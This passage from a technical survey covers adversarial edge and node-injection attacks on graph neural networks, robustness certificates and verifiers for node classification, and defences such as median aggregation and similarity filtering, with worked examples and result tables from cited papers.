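When those 276 targets were attacked separately, adding one edge was enough for 229 (83%) of them, and the other 47 needed two. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that PGA selects vulnerable nodes, but Chen and colleagues found by exhaustive search that one added edge was enough for 80% of all nodes on Cora. That search was more thorough than SGA, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Using SGA to attack the nodes that PGA rejected as well would show how much the filters help.

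The choice of surrogate affected the attack's strength more than the choice of targets on three of the four datasets. On Cora, replacing the GCN surrogate with one that has no ReLU raised accuracy after the attack by 6.3 points, to 72.5%, while choosing targets at random raised it by 3.7 points. PGA's lead over other attacks was much smaller against some defended models. With the GNNGuard defence on Cora, for example, accuracy was about 76.1% after both PGA and another attack by Geisler and colleagues.

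PGA was faster than existing gradient attacks in most cases, especially on larger graphs, because it calculates gradients for fewer edges. On PubMed, PGD took more than 30 minutes and a greedy attack that considers every possible edge took four hours, both far longer than PGA.

### Choosing where to attach new nodes

An attacker who can't change existing papers in a citation network may still be able to publish fake ones. In the KDD Cup 2020 competition, attackers had no access to the model they were attacking and could add at most 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000. They had to decide which existing nodes to connect the new nodes to and what features to give the new nodes.

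*TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) chooses where to attach new nodes before choosing their features. It gives each existing node $v$ a score $\lambda_v$ for how vulnerable its position in the graph makes it, and attaches new nodes to the highest-scoring nodes. It then optimises the new nodes' features on a surrogate model. It adds the new nodes in several rounds.

In a GCN, it matters where an attacker attaches a new node, because the new node has the most weight at nodes with few neighbours. Giving it more edges lets it reach more targets but weakens its effect on each. In one layer, going from 3 edges to 99 reaches 33 times as many nodes, with a fifth of the weight at each. The attacker can make up for some of this loss by giving the new node more extreme features, within any limit on feature values.

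TDGIA lowered the average accuracy of the competition's defended models by 8.08%, compared with 3.7% for the best competition entry. The attacks could differ in both edges and features, so this comparison doesn't show how much the score $\lambda_v$ contributes, although Zou and colleagues report that separate tests support both parts of TDGIA. They also prove that adding nodes can change at least one prediction of any model that uses the edges and doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. The proof sets no budget, so it gives little indication of how easy such an attack is.

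#### Grouping targets in Cluster Attack

*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) takes a given list of targets and chooses which of them should share a fake node. Each target gets one new edge, and the fake nodes are not linked to each other, so choosing the edges amounts to dividing the targets into groups.

The attack first estimates what Wang and colleagues call each target's Adversarial Vulnerability, the feature vector that would make a fake node most damaging to that target. Despite its name, this vector doesn't measure how easily the target can be attacked. To estimate it, the attack connects a fake node to one target, changes the fake node's features one at a time and keeps each change that helps, according to the scores the attacked model returns. It then groups targets with similar vectors, gives each group's fake node the group's average vector and improves that vector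 with further queries.

When Cluster Attack was given ten targets and four fake nodes on Cora, 72% of the targets ended up in the class the attacker wanted. The success rate fell to 62% when Wang and colleagues replaced the vectors representing the targets' weaknesses with random ones before grouping. Grouping by similar weaknesses therefore helps, but it probably isn't the attack's main advantage, judging by the next table, which compares Cluster Attack with a version of Nettack that adds fake nodes one by one.

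| Targets on Cora, with four fake nodes | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Attack | 99% | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Nettack, adding nodes one by one | 68% | 73% | 72% | 70% |

The lead is widest with three targets, where each target can have its own fake node and no grouping is needed, so the lead there must come from the search for damaging features. This search takes many queries, about 20,000 for ten targets on Cora, although the attack still worked well with 40% of that number.

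The attack generally succeeded more often on low-degree targets, which probably also explains why it worked better on some graphs than on others. With 12 targets, its success rate was 67% on a citation network with a mean degree of about 14, but only 15% on a Reddit network with a mean degree of about 100.

### Measuring the noise of an added edge

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, return to attacks on a single target and score each possible new edge before testing it on a surrogate. They define the noise of an edge between the target $u$ and another node $v$ as its aggregation weight multiplied by how much the two nodes' predictions differ:

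$$\mathrm{LN}(u,v)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(|\mathcal{N}_u|+1)(|\mathcal{N}_v|+1)}}\left(-\sum_{c} p_{u,c}\log p_{v,c}\right)$$

Here $p_{u,c}$ is the probability that a surrogate GCN assigns to class $c$ at node $u$. For a given target, $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is the same for every candidate, so the attack leaves it out.

Suppose the target's probabilities for three classes are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A candidate with one neighbour and probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 has a noise value of 2.53. With 15 neighbours, the same candidate would have a value of 1.06. A candidate with one neighbour but less certain probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has a value of 0.90. The noise is therefore higher when a candidate has few neighbours and when the model confidently predicts that it belongs to a different class from the target.

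The simplest of three attacks, NGA, adds the edges with the most noise. NMA uses noise only to make a shortlist five times as long as the budget. It then repeatedly adds the shortlisted edge that most lowers the surrogate's probability for the correct class, until the budget runs out. Fang and colleagues call this change in probability the classification margin, though it ignores the other classes. NMAB also keeps several promising sets of edges at each step, so it can find combinations that a greedy search would miss.

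The table shows how often each attack misled a GCN when the budget equalled the target's degree, and the time per target on PubMed.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Time on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% | 0.01 s |
| NMA | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% | 1.4 s |
| NMAB | 96.8% | 95.3% | 98.4% | 7.3 s |
| Nettack | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% | 30.9 s |

Noise works much better for shortlisting candidates than for making the final choice. NMA is over 20 times as fast as Nettack on PubMed and has a higher success rate on all three datasets. The surrogate probably explains much of the higher success rate, since NMA planned its edges on a GCN and Nettack on a network without the ReLU. When Fang and colleagues attacked a network without the ReLU, Nettack did better than both NMA and NMAB on Cora and PubMed.

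The nodes that NMA chose as new neighbours had a mean degree of 1.7 on Cora, against 4.1 for the whole graph. None came from the target's own class, and 69% came from classes other than the runner-up. Fang and colleagues infer that the runner-up class isn't always the best source of new neighbours, which would be evidence against the way SGA and PGA choose theirs. But the noise formula favours classes other than the runner-up. If the model gives the target's own class a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.4, a node confidently assigned to the runner-up class differs less from the target than one assigned equally confidently to a third class, so it is less likely to reach the shortlist. Running the same search without the shortlist would show which classes the most damaging neighbours come from.

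## What can be proved about a node when edges change

When an attack changes a node's predicted class, anyone can confirm the result by running the model on the altered graph. A failed attack doesn't prove that the node is robust, because it tried only some of the permitted changes. As Hojny, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, an attacker has to find only one permitted change that alters the prediction, while a certificate of robustness has to show that the prediction stays the same under all of them.

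The simplest certificate is an exhaustive search. One such search proved about 20% of Cora's nodes safe against any direct change of one edge. The same search with two changes per node would take about 7.7 billion runs, so certifying nodes against two or more changes requires a method that rules out many graphs at once.

Such methods often leave some nodes undecided. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) certify GCNs against feature changes with the edges fixed. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, they call a certifier sound if every node it marks as robust is robust. The share of nodes that a sound certifier marks is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust. The share that an attack fails to mislead is an upper bound, because any node it misleads is not robust. If a sound certifier marks 60 out of 100 nodes as robust and an attack misleads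 25, between 60 and 75 nodes are robust.

### Certificates from random walks

The certificate by Bojchevski and Günnemann covers models that use the edges only to take a weighted average. In their main example, π-PPNP, a neural network computes class scores for each node from that node's own features. The model then averages these scores over the graph, using personalised PageRank as the weights. The weights for a target $t$ come from a random walk that starts at $t$. At each step, the walk follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ and jumps back to $t$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The weight $\pi_t(u)$ is the long-run share of time the walk spends at node $u$.

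Let $\delta_u$ be node $u$'s own score for the target's predicted class minus its own score for some other class. The target's margin over that other class is

$$m(t)=\sum_u \pi_t(u)\,\delta_u$$

Changing edges alters the weights $\pi_t(u)$ but not the values $\delta_u$, so the margin is a linear function of the PageRank weights. The attacker tries to redirect the walk towards nodes where $\delta_u$ is negative.

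Bojchevski and Günnemann call an edge fragile if the attacker may add or remove it, and treat all other edges as fixed. Just 20 fragile edges give about a million possible graphs. A local budget limits how many edges leaving each node can change, and a global budget limits the total. Certifying a node requires finding the worst-case margin over all graphs within these budgets.

#### Why local budgets allow an exact answer

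The margin also satisfies a simple equation at every node $v$:

$$m(v)=(1-\alpha)\,\delta_v+\alpha\cdot(\text{average of } m \text{ over the nodes that } v \text{ links to})$$

The attacker can therefore lower $m(v)$ by linking $v$ to a node whose value is below this average or removing a link to a node whose value is above it. The algorithm uses this rule.

1. Start from any permitted graph and compute $m$ for every node.
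2. At each node, find the fragile edges whose change would lower $m$ most, and change as many of them as the local budget allows.
3. Recompute $m$ on the new graph and repeat until the choice of edges no longer changes.

Making the best choice at each node works because a change at one node does not use another node's budget, and lowering $m$ at one node never raises it elsewhere. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the algorithm finds the worst graph. For a given pair of classes, that graph is the same for every target, so one run per pair is enough for all nodes, or at most 49 runs for the seven classes of Cora-ML. When the worst-case margin is negative, the algorithm has also found a graph on which the prediction changes, so no node remains undecided.

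A small example shows how $\alpha$ matters. Suppose the target has $d$ neighbours that link only back to it, and all of these nodes have $\delta=+1$. The attacker adds $k$ links from the target to a distant group of nodes that link only to each other and have $\delta=-1$. For $\alpha$ above 1/2, the margin turns negative when

$$k>\frac{1-\alpha^2}{2\alpha-1}\,d$$

With $\alpha=0.85$, the value used in most of the experiments, the attacker needs about 0.40 links per neighbour, or one link at a target with two neighbours and five at a target with 12. With $\alpha=0.7$, the walk returns to the target more often, and the attacker needs three links at the first target and 16 at the second. Bojchevski and Günnemann similarly found that lowering $\alpha$ certified more nodes, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5%.

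#### Why a global budget is harder

With a global budget, each change at one node leaves fewer for the others, so the attacker can no longer choose changes at each node separately. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this makes the problem computationally hard, because it includes the known hard problem of choosing the $k$ new links that most increase a web page's PageRank.

For this case, their lower bound on the margin comes from a linear programme that can count a changed edge as less than one. The count is the share of time the walk spends at the edge's starting node, divided by the largest share that any permitted graph could produce. If the walk visits that node half as often as it could, the change counts as half an edge. The programme can therefore allow more changes than a real attacker could make, so a positive bound still proves that the node is robust. If the bound is negative,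 one can run the real model with the changes that the programme selected, as with the certificates for feature changes.

#### What the results show about purity and degree

On Cora-ML and Citeseer, nodes with high purity tended to have high worst-case margins, so more of them were certifiably robust. This extends the earlier finding from feature changes to edge changes, though for a different model. Bojchevski and Günnemann don't specify whether they measured purity with true or predicted classes. If they used predicted classes, some of the link would be automatic, because nearby nodes contribute to each other's scores. They certify that a node's predicted class won't change, not that it is correct, so a certified node may be misclassified.

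The experiments can't show whether degree protects a node, because the local budget, which limits how many of a node's edges the attacker can change, depends on degree. A node with $d$ edges has a budget of $d-11+s$, or zero if that is negative, where $s$ sets the strength of the attack. At $s=6$, the attacker can't change any edges of a node with five or fewer, but can change seven edges of a node with 12. Bojchevski and Günnemann chose this rule because earlier studies had found high-degree nodes more robust. They also fixed enough edges to keep the graph connected, which prevents the attacker from cutting off a node.

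Many more nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. π-PPNP was more robust than label propagation, which spreads the known labels over the graph without using features. When Bojchevski and Günnemann included the worst-case margin in training, the share of certified nodes rose by up to about 13%, and the F1 score on Citeseer rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training loss.

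The method excludes the standard GCN because a GCN applies a ReLU between two rounds of mixing, so its scores are not a linear function of any fixed set of weights on the nodes. Zügner and Günnemann published a separate certificate for GCNs under structural changes in 2020. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes most methods of this kind as approximate, so they can leave nodes undecided.

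### Deleting edges at random to intercept an attacker

Another approach changes the model so that an attacker's influence often doesn't reach the target node. In *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) run a graph neural network on many randomly altered copies of the graph and take the majority vote as the prediction. In each copy, they delete each edge with probability $p_d$ and mask all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. This works with any network that passes information along edges, including a GCN.

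The certificate covers an attacker who controls some nodes and can change all their features after training, while the edges stay fixed. It depends on the paths between nodes, so it doesn't cover added edges, which could open any number of new paths. The same argument also covers adding or deleting a node whose connections are known.

An attacked node $w$ can affect the target in a given copy only if its features are unmasked and at least one path to the target has kept all its edges. For a network with $k$ layers, only paths of up to $k$ edges matter. The probability that the attacker's influence arrives is at most

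$$\Delta_w=(1-p_a)\left[1-\prod_{q}\left(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right]$$

The product runs over all paths $q$ from $w$ to the target that visit no node twice, and $|q|$ is the number of edges in $q$. The formula gives the exact probability for one- and two-layer networks.

Scholten and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker decides the vote in every copy where the influence arrives. The attacker can then move a share $\Delta_w$ of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than $2\Delta_w$.

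#### Distance against number of paths

The table uses two layers with $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$, values from one of the paper's experiments on Cora-ML.

| Attacked node | Chance of reaching the target | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Neighbour, no shared neighbours | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Neighbour, one shared neighbour | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Two steps away, one path | 0.10 | 0.20 |
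| Two steps away, two paths | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Two steps away, three paths | 0.18 | 0.35 |

If the leading class gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 35%, the lead is 0.25. With that lead, the prediction is certified against an attacked node two steps away with one path to the target, but not against an attacked neighbour. Distance helps less when there are several paths, since a node two steps away with two paths reaches the target slightly more often than a neighbour with one. Triangles weaken the guarantee because they give a neighbour a second path to the target.

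With several attacked nodes, the chance that at least one gets through is at most $1-\prod_i(1-\Delta_i)$. Once this bound reaches 0.5, no certificate is possible, even if the vote is unanimous. At the settings above, the limit is four attacked neighbours or six attacked nodes two steps away, with one path each.

Removing edges before the attack makes the guarantee stronger. Scholten and colleagues reduced the number of edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606, counting each direction separately. This clearly improved robustness to attacks from two steps away, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. The result assumes that the attacker can't interfere with how the edges are removed.

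The certificate doesn't reflect the protection that a high degree gives a node. For a given lead, one attacked neighbour counts the same whether the target has 2 neighbours or 12, although a GCN gives that neighbour much less weight when there are 12. A node without a certificate may therefore still be quite hard to mislead.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because Scholten and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 3,000 random copies. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence and applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the underlying network on the full graph. Scholten and colleagues also tested smoothed GCNs, but networks with attention weights gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness. They suspect that the GCN's degree weights work poorly when edges are removed at random.

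### Exact verification with a constraint solver

GNNev, which Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska first released in August 2025, gives exact answers for a network without smoothing it. (This is a different Liu from the one behind GraD.) It handles GraphSAGE networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean, but not the GCN's square-root weights. The attacker can add or remove edges from a given list, within local and global budgets, and change features within set ranges.

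GNNev encodes the whole network as a set of constraints, with an on/off variable for each edge the attacker may change. A solver then searches for a permitted setting that gives another class a score at least as high as the predicted class's. If none exists, the node is robust.

GNNev narrows the search by first computing the range of values each aggregated feature can take. Suppose a node has neighbours with values 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker can delete one edge. The sum can then be anywhere from 3 to 6, the mean from 1.5 to 2.5 and the maximum from 2 to 3. The sum has the widest range, and the difference grows with each layer. On Yelp, a network for detecting fraudulent reviews, the average range after three layers was about 712 for sums, 111 for maxima and 12 for means.

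The solver then works backwards from the last layer. At first, it lets the values from the previous layer be anything within their ranges. If the prediction can't change even with this extra freedom, the node is robust and the search can stop. Otherwise, the solver adds the constraints for the previous layer and tries again, keeping its earlier results. If the prediction can still change once all layers are included, the solver has found a successful attack.

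Starting with the last layer cut the average time per node by 4% to 24% on Cora and Citeseer with two deletions allowed, depending on the dataset and the aggregation.

#### How many nodes it decides

Liu and colleagues tested three-layer networks and allowed up to 300 seconds per node. The table shows results for networks that use sums, when the attacker can only delete edges.

| Deletions allowed | Cora, decided | Cora, robust | Citeseer, decided | Citeseer, robust |
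|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 of 2,708 | 2,544 | 3,312 of 3,312 | 3,160 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 2,404 | 3,312 | 3,081 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 2,259 | 3,308 | 3,010 |
| 10 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 3,308 | 2,990 |
| 50 | 2,708 | 2,251 | 3,295 | 2,980 |

The average time per node was between 5 and 10 seconds. However, the robust counts are too generous, because this experiment checked only one alternative class per node. Liu and colleagues did this to match the earlier verifier by Hojny and colleagues, which makes the same simplification. On Cora, a node that counts as robust here could still change to any of five other classes. (Although the formulation in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* also allows added edges, the program itself handles only deletions.)

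Liu and colleagues also checked all alternative classes. Most nodes that lost their robustness did so within three changes. On Cora, Citeseer and the Amazon fraud network, models that aggregate by mean were clearly less robust to deletions than those that use sums or maxima. The mean is the closest of the three to the GCN's aggregation, but one can't assume the result carries over to the GCN.

For added edges, the list included only one randomly chosen new edge pointing to each node. GNNev then decided every node tested on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. On Citeseer, it left 152 nodes undecided when the network used maxima and the attacker could make ten changes.

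#### The cost of a large neighbourhood

The number of nodes within three steps of the target matters much more than the size of the whole graph (11,944 nodes for Amazon and 45,954 for Yelp). If $N$ nodes are within three steps, the constraints contain at most $N^2$ on/off variables and $5N^2D$ continuous ones, where $D$ is the total number of features and hidden units per node across the layers. For the three-layer network on Cora, $D$ is 1,504, so the limit on continuous variables is about 750,000 when $N$ is 10 and 75 million when $N$ is 100. Real graphs are sparse, so the actual numbers are lower.

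Solving time can grow faster than the number of variables, because each edge added to the attacker's list doubles the number of possible graphs. Liu and colleagues don't report solving times by neighbourhood size. For Amazon and Yelp, they tested 1,000 correctly classified nodes in each dataset, choosing only from those with 2 to 200 nodes within three steps. They therefore left out the nodes with the largest neighbourhoods, and they don't break the results down by degree.

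Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replace the general solver with a fast check that returns yes, no or unknown. When the result is unknown, their tool, RobLight, picks an undecided edge and checks the graph with and without it. In the worst case, the number of checks still doubles with each undecided edge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but RobLight handles only structural changes and doesn't produce a proof that a separate program could check.

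### The gap between certified and attacked nodes

| | PageRank certificate | Message interception | GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Random-walk models such as π-PPNP | Majority vote over thinned graphs, for most graph networks | GraphSAGE with sum, maximum or mean |
| Attacker changes | Edges | All features of some nodes | Listed edges, and features |
| Guarantee | Exact with local budgets, lower bound with a global one | 99% confidence | Exact, if the solver finishes |
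| Why nodes stay undecided | The global budget is undercharged | Every arrival counts as a lost vote | The time limit runs out |

One cannot subtract the certified share in one study from the attacked share in another, because the studies use different models and permit different changes. GNNev's figures for deletions, for example, aren't directly comparable with the finding that a single edge misleads about 80% of nodes on Cora, because that finding depends on added edges.

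For additions, the gap comes mostly from how many possible edges are considered. The exhaustive search on Cora could connect each target to any of more than 2,400 other nodes, and needed only one edge that changed the prediction. If GNNev certifies a node against one random new edge, a better-chosen edge could easily still change its prediction. Considering every possible new neighbour would also mean including all their neighbourhoods, so the constraints would have to cover most of the graph.

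The PageRank certificate covers any added edge, but only for models without a ReLU between rounds of mixing. Scholten and colleagues point to an earlier smoothing method that can certify any model against edge changes, but its guarantee, too, is for the majority vote. Of the results described here, only the exhaustive search gives exact answers for a standard GCN when the attacker can add any edge, and it covers just one direct change.

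## Defences that limit the effect of a single neighbour

In a standard GCN, only an added neighbour's features and aggregation weight limit its effect. A defence can change the aggregation step to reduce the influence of extreme features, or delete suspicious edges before aggregation. Choosing the training nodes more carefully, by contrast, does not change aggregation.

### The breakdown point of the mean, the trimmed mean and the median

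Chen and colleagues, who ran the exhaustive single-edge search on Cora and Citeseer, blame the success of such attacks on the weighted mean. They compare the breakdown points of different ways to summarise a node's inputs. Suppose a node's closed neighbourhood supplies $n$ clean values of one feature and the attacker adds $m$ values of any size. The breakdown point of a summary is $m/(n+m)$ for the smallest $m$ that can move it without limit.

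A weighted mean breaks down at $m=1$, because an added value $x$ with weight $w$ contributes $wx$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows. Its breakdown point is therefore $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible.

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. If the attacker adds $n-1$ huge values to the $n$ clean ones, the middle of the $2n-1$ values is still the largest clean value. If the attacker adds one more, the median becomes the average of the largest clean value and a corrupted one. The median therefore breaks down at $m=n$, so its breakdown point is 1/2.

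The trimmed mean discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With $N=n+m$ values, it discards $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor$ at each end (rounding down), so it breaks down when the attacker supplies $\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1$ values, which gives a breakdown point of $(\lfloor\alpha N\rfloor+1)/N$. The table shows how many corrupted inputs it takes to break each summary.

| Clean inputs (degree) | Mean | Trimmed, $\alpha=0.10$ | Trimmed, $\alpha=0.45$ | Median |
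|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 (12) | 1 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 64 (63) | 1 | 8 | 53 | 64 |

Light trimming has no effect on small neighbourhoods. With 10% trimming and fewer than nine clean inputs, the number of values to discard rounds down to zero. Chen and colleagues use 45% trimming, which makes the trimmed mean almost a median.

#### Why high-degree nodes resist anyway

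The breakdown point explains why one edge can be enough to mislead a node, but not why nodes with many neighbours are harder to mislead. The mean's breakdown point falls as degree rises, from 1/3 with two clean inputs to 1/14 with 13, so ranking nodes by it would make the hubs look the most fragile.

The missing ingredient is a limit on the features. A paper in Cora either contains a word or doesn't, so there is a limit to how strongly it can point to the wrong class. Suppose the $n$ clean inputs are all +1 and no attacker's input can go below $-B$. A plain average turns negative when

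$$m>\frac{n}{B}$$

With $B=5$, that takes one added node against three clean inputs and three added nodes against 13. The mean therefore does protect high-degree nodes once the inputs are bounded, and the number of edges an attacker needs grows in proportion to $n$, as in the earlier worked examples.

In the same example, the median turns negative at three and 13 added nodes, so its protection also depends on a node's degree. Its advantage over the mean is a factor of about $B$, but this advantage disappears if the attacker's nodes are no more extreme than the honest ones. The median also does not use the GCN's degree weights, so the attacker no longer gains by choosing an added node with few neighbours.

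A summary can also give the wrong answer without breaking down. If a paper's own value is +1 and its only neighbour's is −0.5, their median is 0.25. Any added value below −0.5 moves the median to −0.5, which is finite but has the wrong sign. The attacker needs one added edge for this, although the median breaks down only at two. Papers with mixed neighbours therefore remain vulnerable, because the median preserves the sign of the majority and gives little protection when the values are almost evenly split.

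### The median under Nettack

Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted mean in a two-layer GCN with a median or a trimmed mean, computed separately for each feature. Without an attack, accuracy stayed about the same (on Cora, 87.0% with the median and 86.6% with the mean). They then used Nettack to run evasion attacks on 1,000 random test nodes, with budgets from one to five. Their score multiplies the accuracy at each budget by the budget and adds up the results, so a model that classified every node correctly at every budget would score 15.

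| Score out of 15 | GCN | Jaccard filter | SimPGCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, direct | 2.05 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Citeseer, direct | 1.98 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| PubMed, direct | 1.14 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 3.80 | 3.71 |
| Cora, indirect | 9.50 | 10.79 | 11.27 | 11.53 | 11.52 |
| Citeseer, indirect | 7.81 | 8.71 | 9.44 | 9.03 | 9.43 |
| PubMed, indirect | 9.12 | 9.37 | 12.46 | 11.79 | 11.89 |

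The Jaccard filter deletes edges between papers with no words in common, and SimPGCN balances information from the edges with the similarity of the nodes' features.

Changing only the aggregation step more than doubled the score against direct attacks on Cora and more than tripled it on PubMed, which is good evidence that the mean is part of the problem. The change is still far from a solution. Divided by 15, the score is a weighted average of accuracy, and on Cora this average rises from 14% to only 31%. It stays low because a typical Cora paper has about four neighbours, so the median has five clean inputs, counting the paper itself, and breaks down when an attacker adds five more. Budgets of four and five account for 60% of the weight in that average.

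Nettack also chooses its edges using a surrogate model that takes weighted averages. It favours new neighbours with extreme evidence for a wrong class, which are the inputs that a median discards. An attacker who knew about the median would instead look for nodes that shift the middle value in as many features as possible. The experiment doesn't include such an attack.

### Soft Medoid and Soft Median

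The median also has the drawback of treating each feature separately, so its result may resemble none of the inputs. For example, three neighbours with strong but different features, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), have a median of (0,0,0).

Soft Medoid, which Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020, compares whole vectors. A medoid is the input with the smallest total distance to the others, and the soft version takes a weighted average that gives little weight to inputs far from the rest. Chen and colleagues describe their own method as close to Soft Medoid but didn't include Soft Medoid in their experiments, so their results can't show which is more robust.

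Geisler and colleagues later developed a relative called Soft Median, which measures each neighbour's distance from the median of the neighbourhood. If $c_u$ is that distance and $A_{vu}$ the usual weight, the new weight is proportional to

$$A_{vu}\,e^{-c_u/T}$$

where a small $T$ makes the rule stricter. (This leaves out a scaling factor.) Take three clean inputs of 1 with equal weights, $T=1$ and one added input. If the added value is −1, the plain mean falls to 0.5 and the Soft Median only to 0.91. If it is −9, the mean falls to −1.5, but the Soft Median is back at 0.9998, because the weight shrinks much faster than the value grows. The most damaging value is about −0.1, and even that lowers the result only to 0.89.

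The attacker therefore needs several added nodes and does best when each is a moderate outlier. The median in the formula is weighted, so the added nodes can pull it away once they hold half of the total weight. The weighting also means that an added node with few neighbours again counts for more than a hub.

The full defence, Soft-Median-GDC, also replaces each node's neighbours with up to 64 nodes selected by personalised PageRank. This gives a paper with one citation many more inputs, but probably less protection than 64 real neighbours would, because an added edge also changes which nodes PageRank selects.

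### Filtering edges by similarity

The Jaccard filter in the table above comes from Wu and colleagues. It deletes an edge before training if the Jaccard index of the two papers it connects is at or below a threshold. For continuous features, one can use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

An attacker can get around the filter by choosing papers that pass it. By the earlier estimate for papers with 20 words each, about a quarter of pairs share at least one word. With a threshold of zero, a target on Cora would therefore still have around 600 possible new neighbours, and probably more. The filter also does not remove a paper that shares a few words with the target but has a hundred others that point to another topic.

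Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, object that such filters rely on rules of thumb about what a suspicious edge looks like. Their alternative scores an edge by its effect on a quantity that they call graph kernel complexity,

$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}$$

The matrix $H$ measures how similar the nodes' aggregated features are, $N$ is the number of nodes, and $y$ holds provisional labels from a clustering algorithm. A low GKC means that nodes with similar aggregated features tend to have the same provisional label. The method removes each edge in turn, records the change in GKC, and then deletes the edges whose removal changed GKC the most.

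The reasoning has two problems. The score is the absolute value of the change, so an edge can score highly whether removing it would make the graph harder or easier to learn. The theorem meant to justify the deletions gives an upper bound on the error after removing an edge, and that bound rises with the edge's score. It therefore doesn't imply that deleting high-scoring edges helps. The method may still work in practice if attacks add most of the edges with large effects, but then it is a rule of thumb too. Jia and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, all of which perturb the graph before the defence is applied, so none is designed to get past the filter.

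### Low-rank approximation

SVD-GCN weakens suspicious edges based on the graph's overall structure rather than node features. It splits the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere, into simple patterns that add up to it, keeps only the largest ones, and passes their sum to a GCN. Large patterns tend to describe hubs and big groups of nodes. An isolated edge between two obscure papers fits none of them well, so it loses most of its weight.

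This works against Nettack because Nettack mainly affects the small patterns. The weakness is that not all edges do. Let $P_{jj}$ be the share of a change at node $j$ that survives the approximation, which one can calculate from the patterns that the defence keeps. The weight of an added edge between $i$ and $j$ after the approximation is then roughly

$$\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}$$

Suppose the graph consists of two stars, each with one hub and 100 leaves, and the defence keeps four patterns, which are enough to reproduce both stars exactly. Each hub has $P=1$ and each leaf has $P=0.01$. An added edge keeps about 1% of its weight if it joins leaves of different stars, and about half if it joins a leaf to the other star's hub.

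Chang, Rong and colleagues, in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, also argue that keeping the large-scale components of a graph is not safe in general. They estimate how an added edge changes an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the normalised adjacency matrix. If $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the entries of its eigenvector at the two ends of the edge, the change is

$$\Delta\lambda=2x_ux_v-\lambda\,(x_u^2+x_v^2)$$

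With $\lambda=0.9$ and both entries equal to 0.1, the change is 0.002. If the entries are 0.1 and −0.1, it is −0.038, which is 19 times as large in magnitude. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, entries of opposite sign often belong to different communities, so a large-scale component can be quite sensitive to the edges between communities that attackers tend to add.

The formal theorem deserves less weight than the formula because Chang and colleagues assume that the eigenvectors form a complete set of perpendicular vectors without negative entries. Two such vectors can be perpendicular only if no node has a positive entry in both. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N$ eigenvectors, so each would have a positive entry for only one node, which happens only in a graph without edges. Attacks on low-rank defences provide better evidence against them.

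### Attacks designed for each defence

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defence. Most had been tested only against attacks planned on an undefended GCN. The researchers sorted the 49 defences by type, picked seven popular ones before running any experiments, and designed attacks for each.

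| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps the largest patterns in the graph | Favours edges that survive the approximation |
| GNNGuard | Filters edges by similarity in every layer | Keeps gradients for edges below the threshold, so it can still evaluate them |
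| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives outlying neighbours little weight | Measures distances to all nodes, so every possible edge has a gradient |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph during training | Plans on several models with different random starts |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Uses ordinary gradients on the defended model |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly masked features | Starts from an attack on ProGNN when poisoning |

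The attacker in this study knows the model, its parameters and the data. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers also used a greedy search. It tries every possible edge change at the target or its neighbours, runs the defended model on each result, makes the most damaging change and repeats. The search needs no gradients, so it works against any defence without modification, and it was often the strongest attack.

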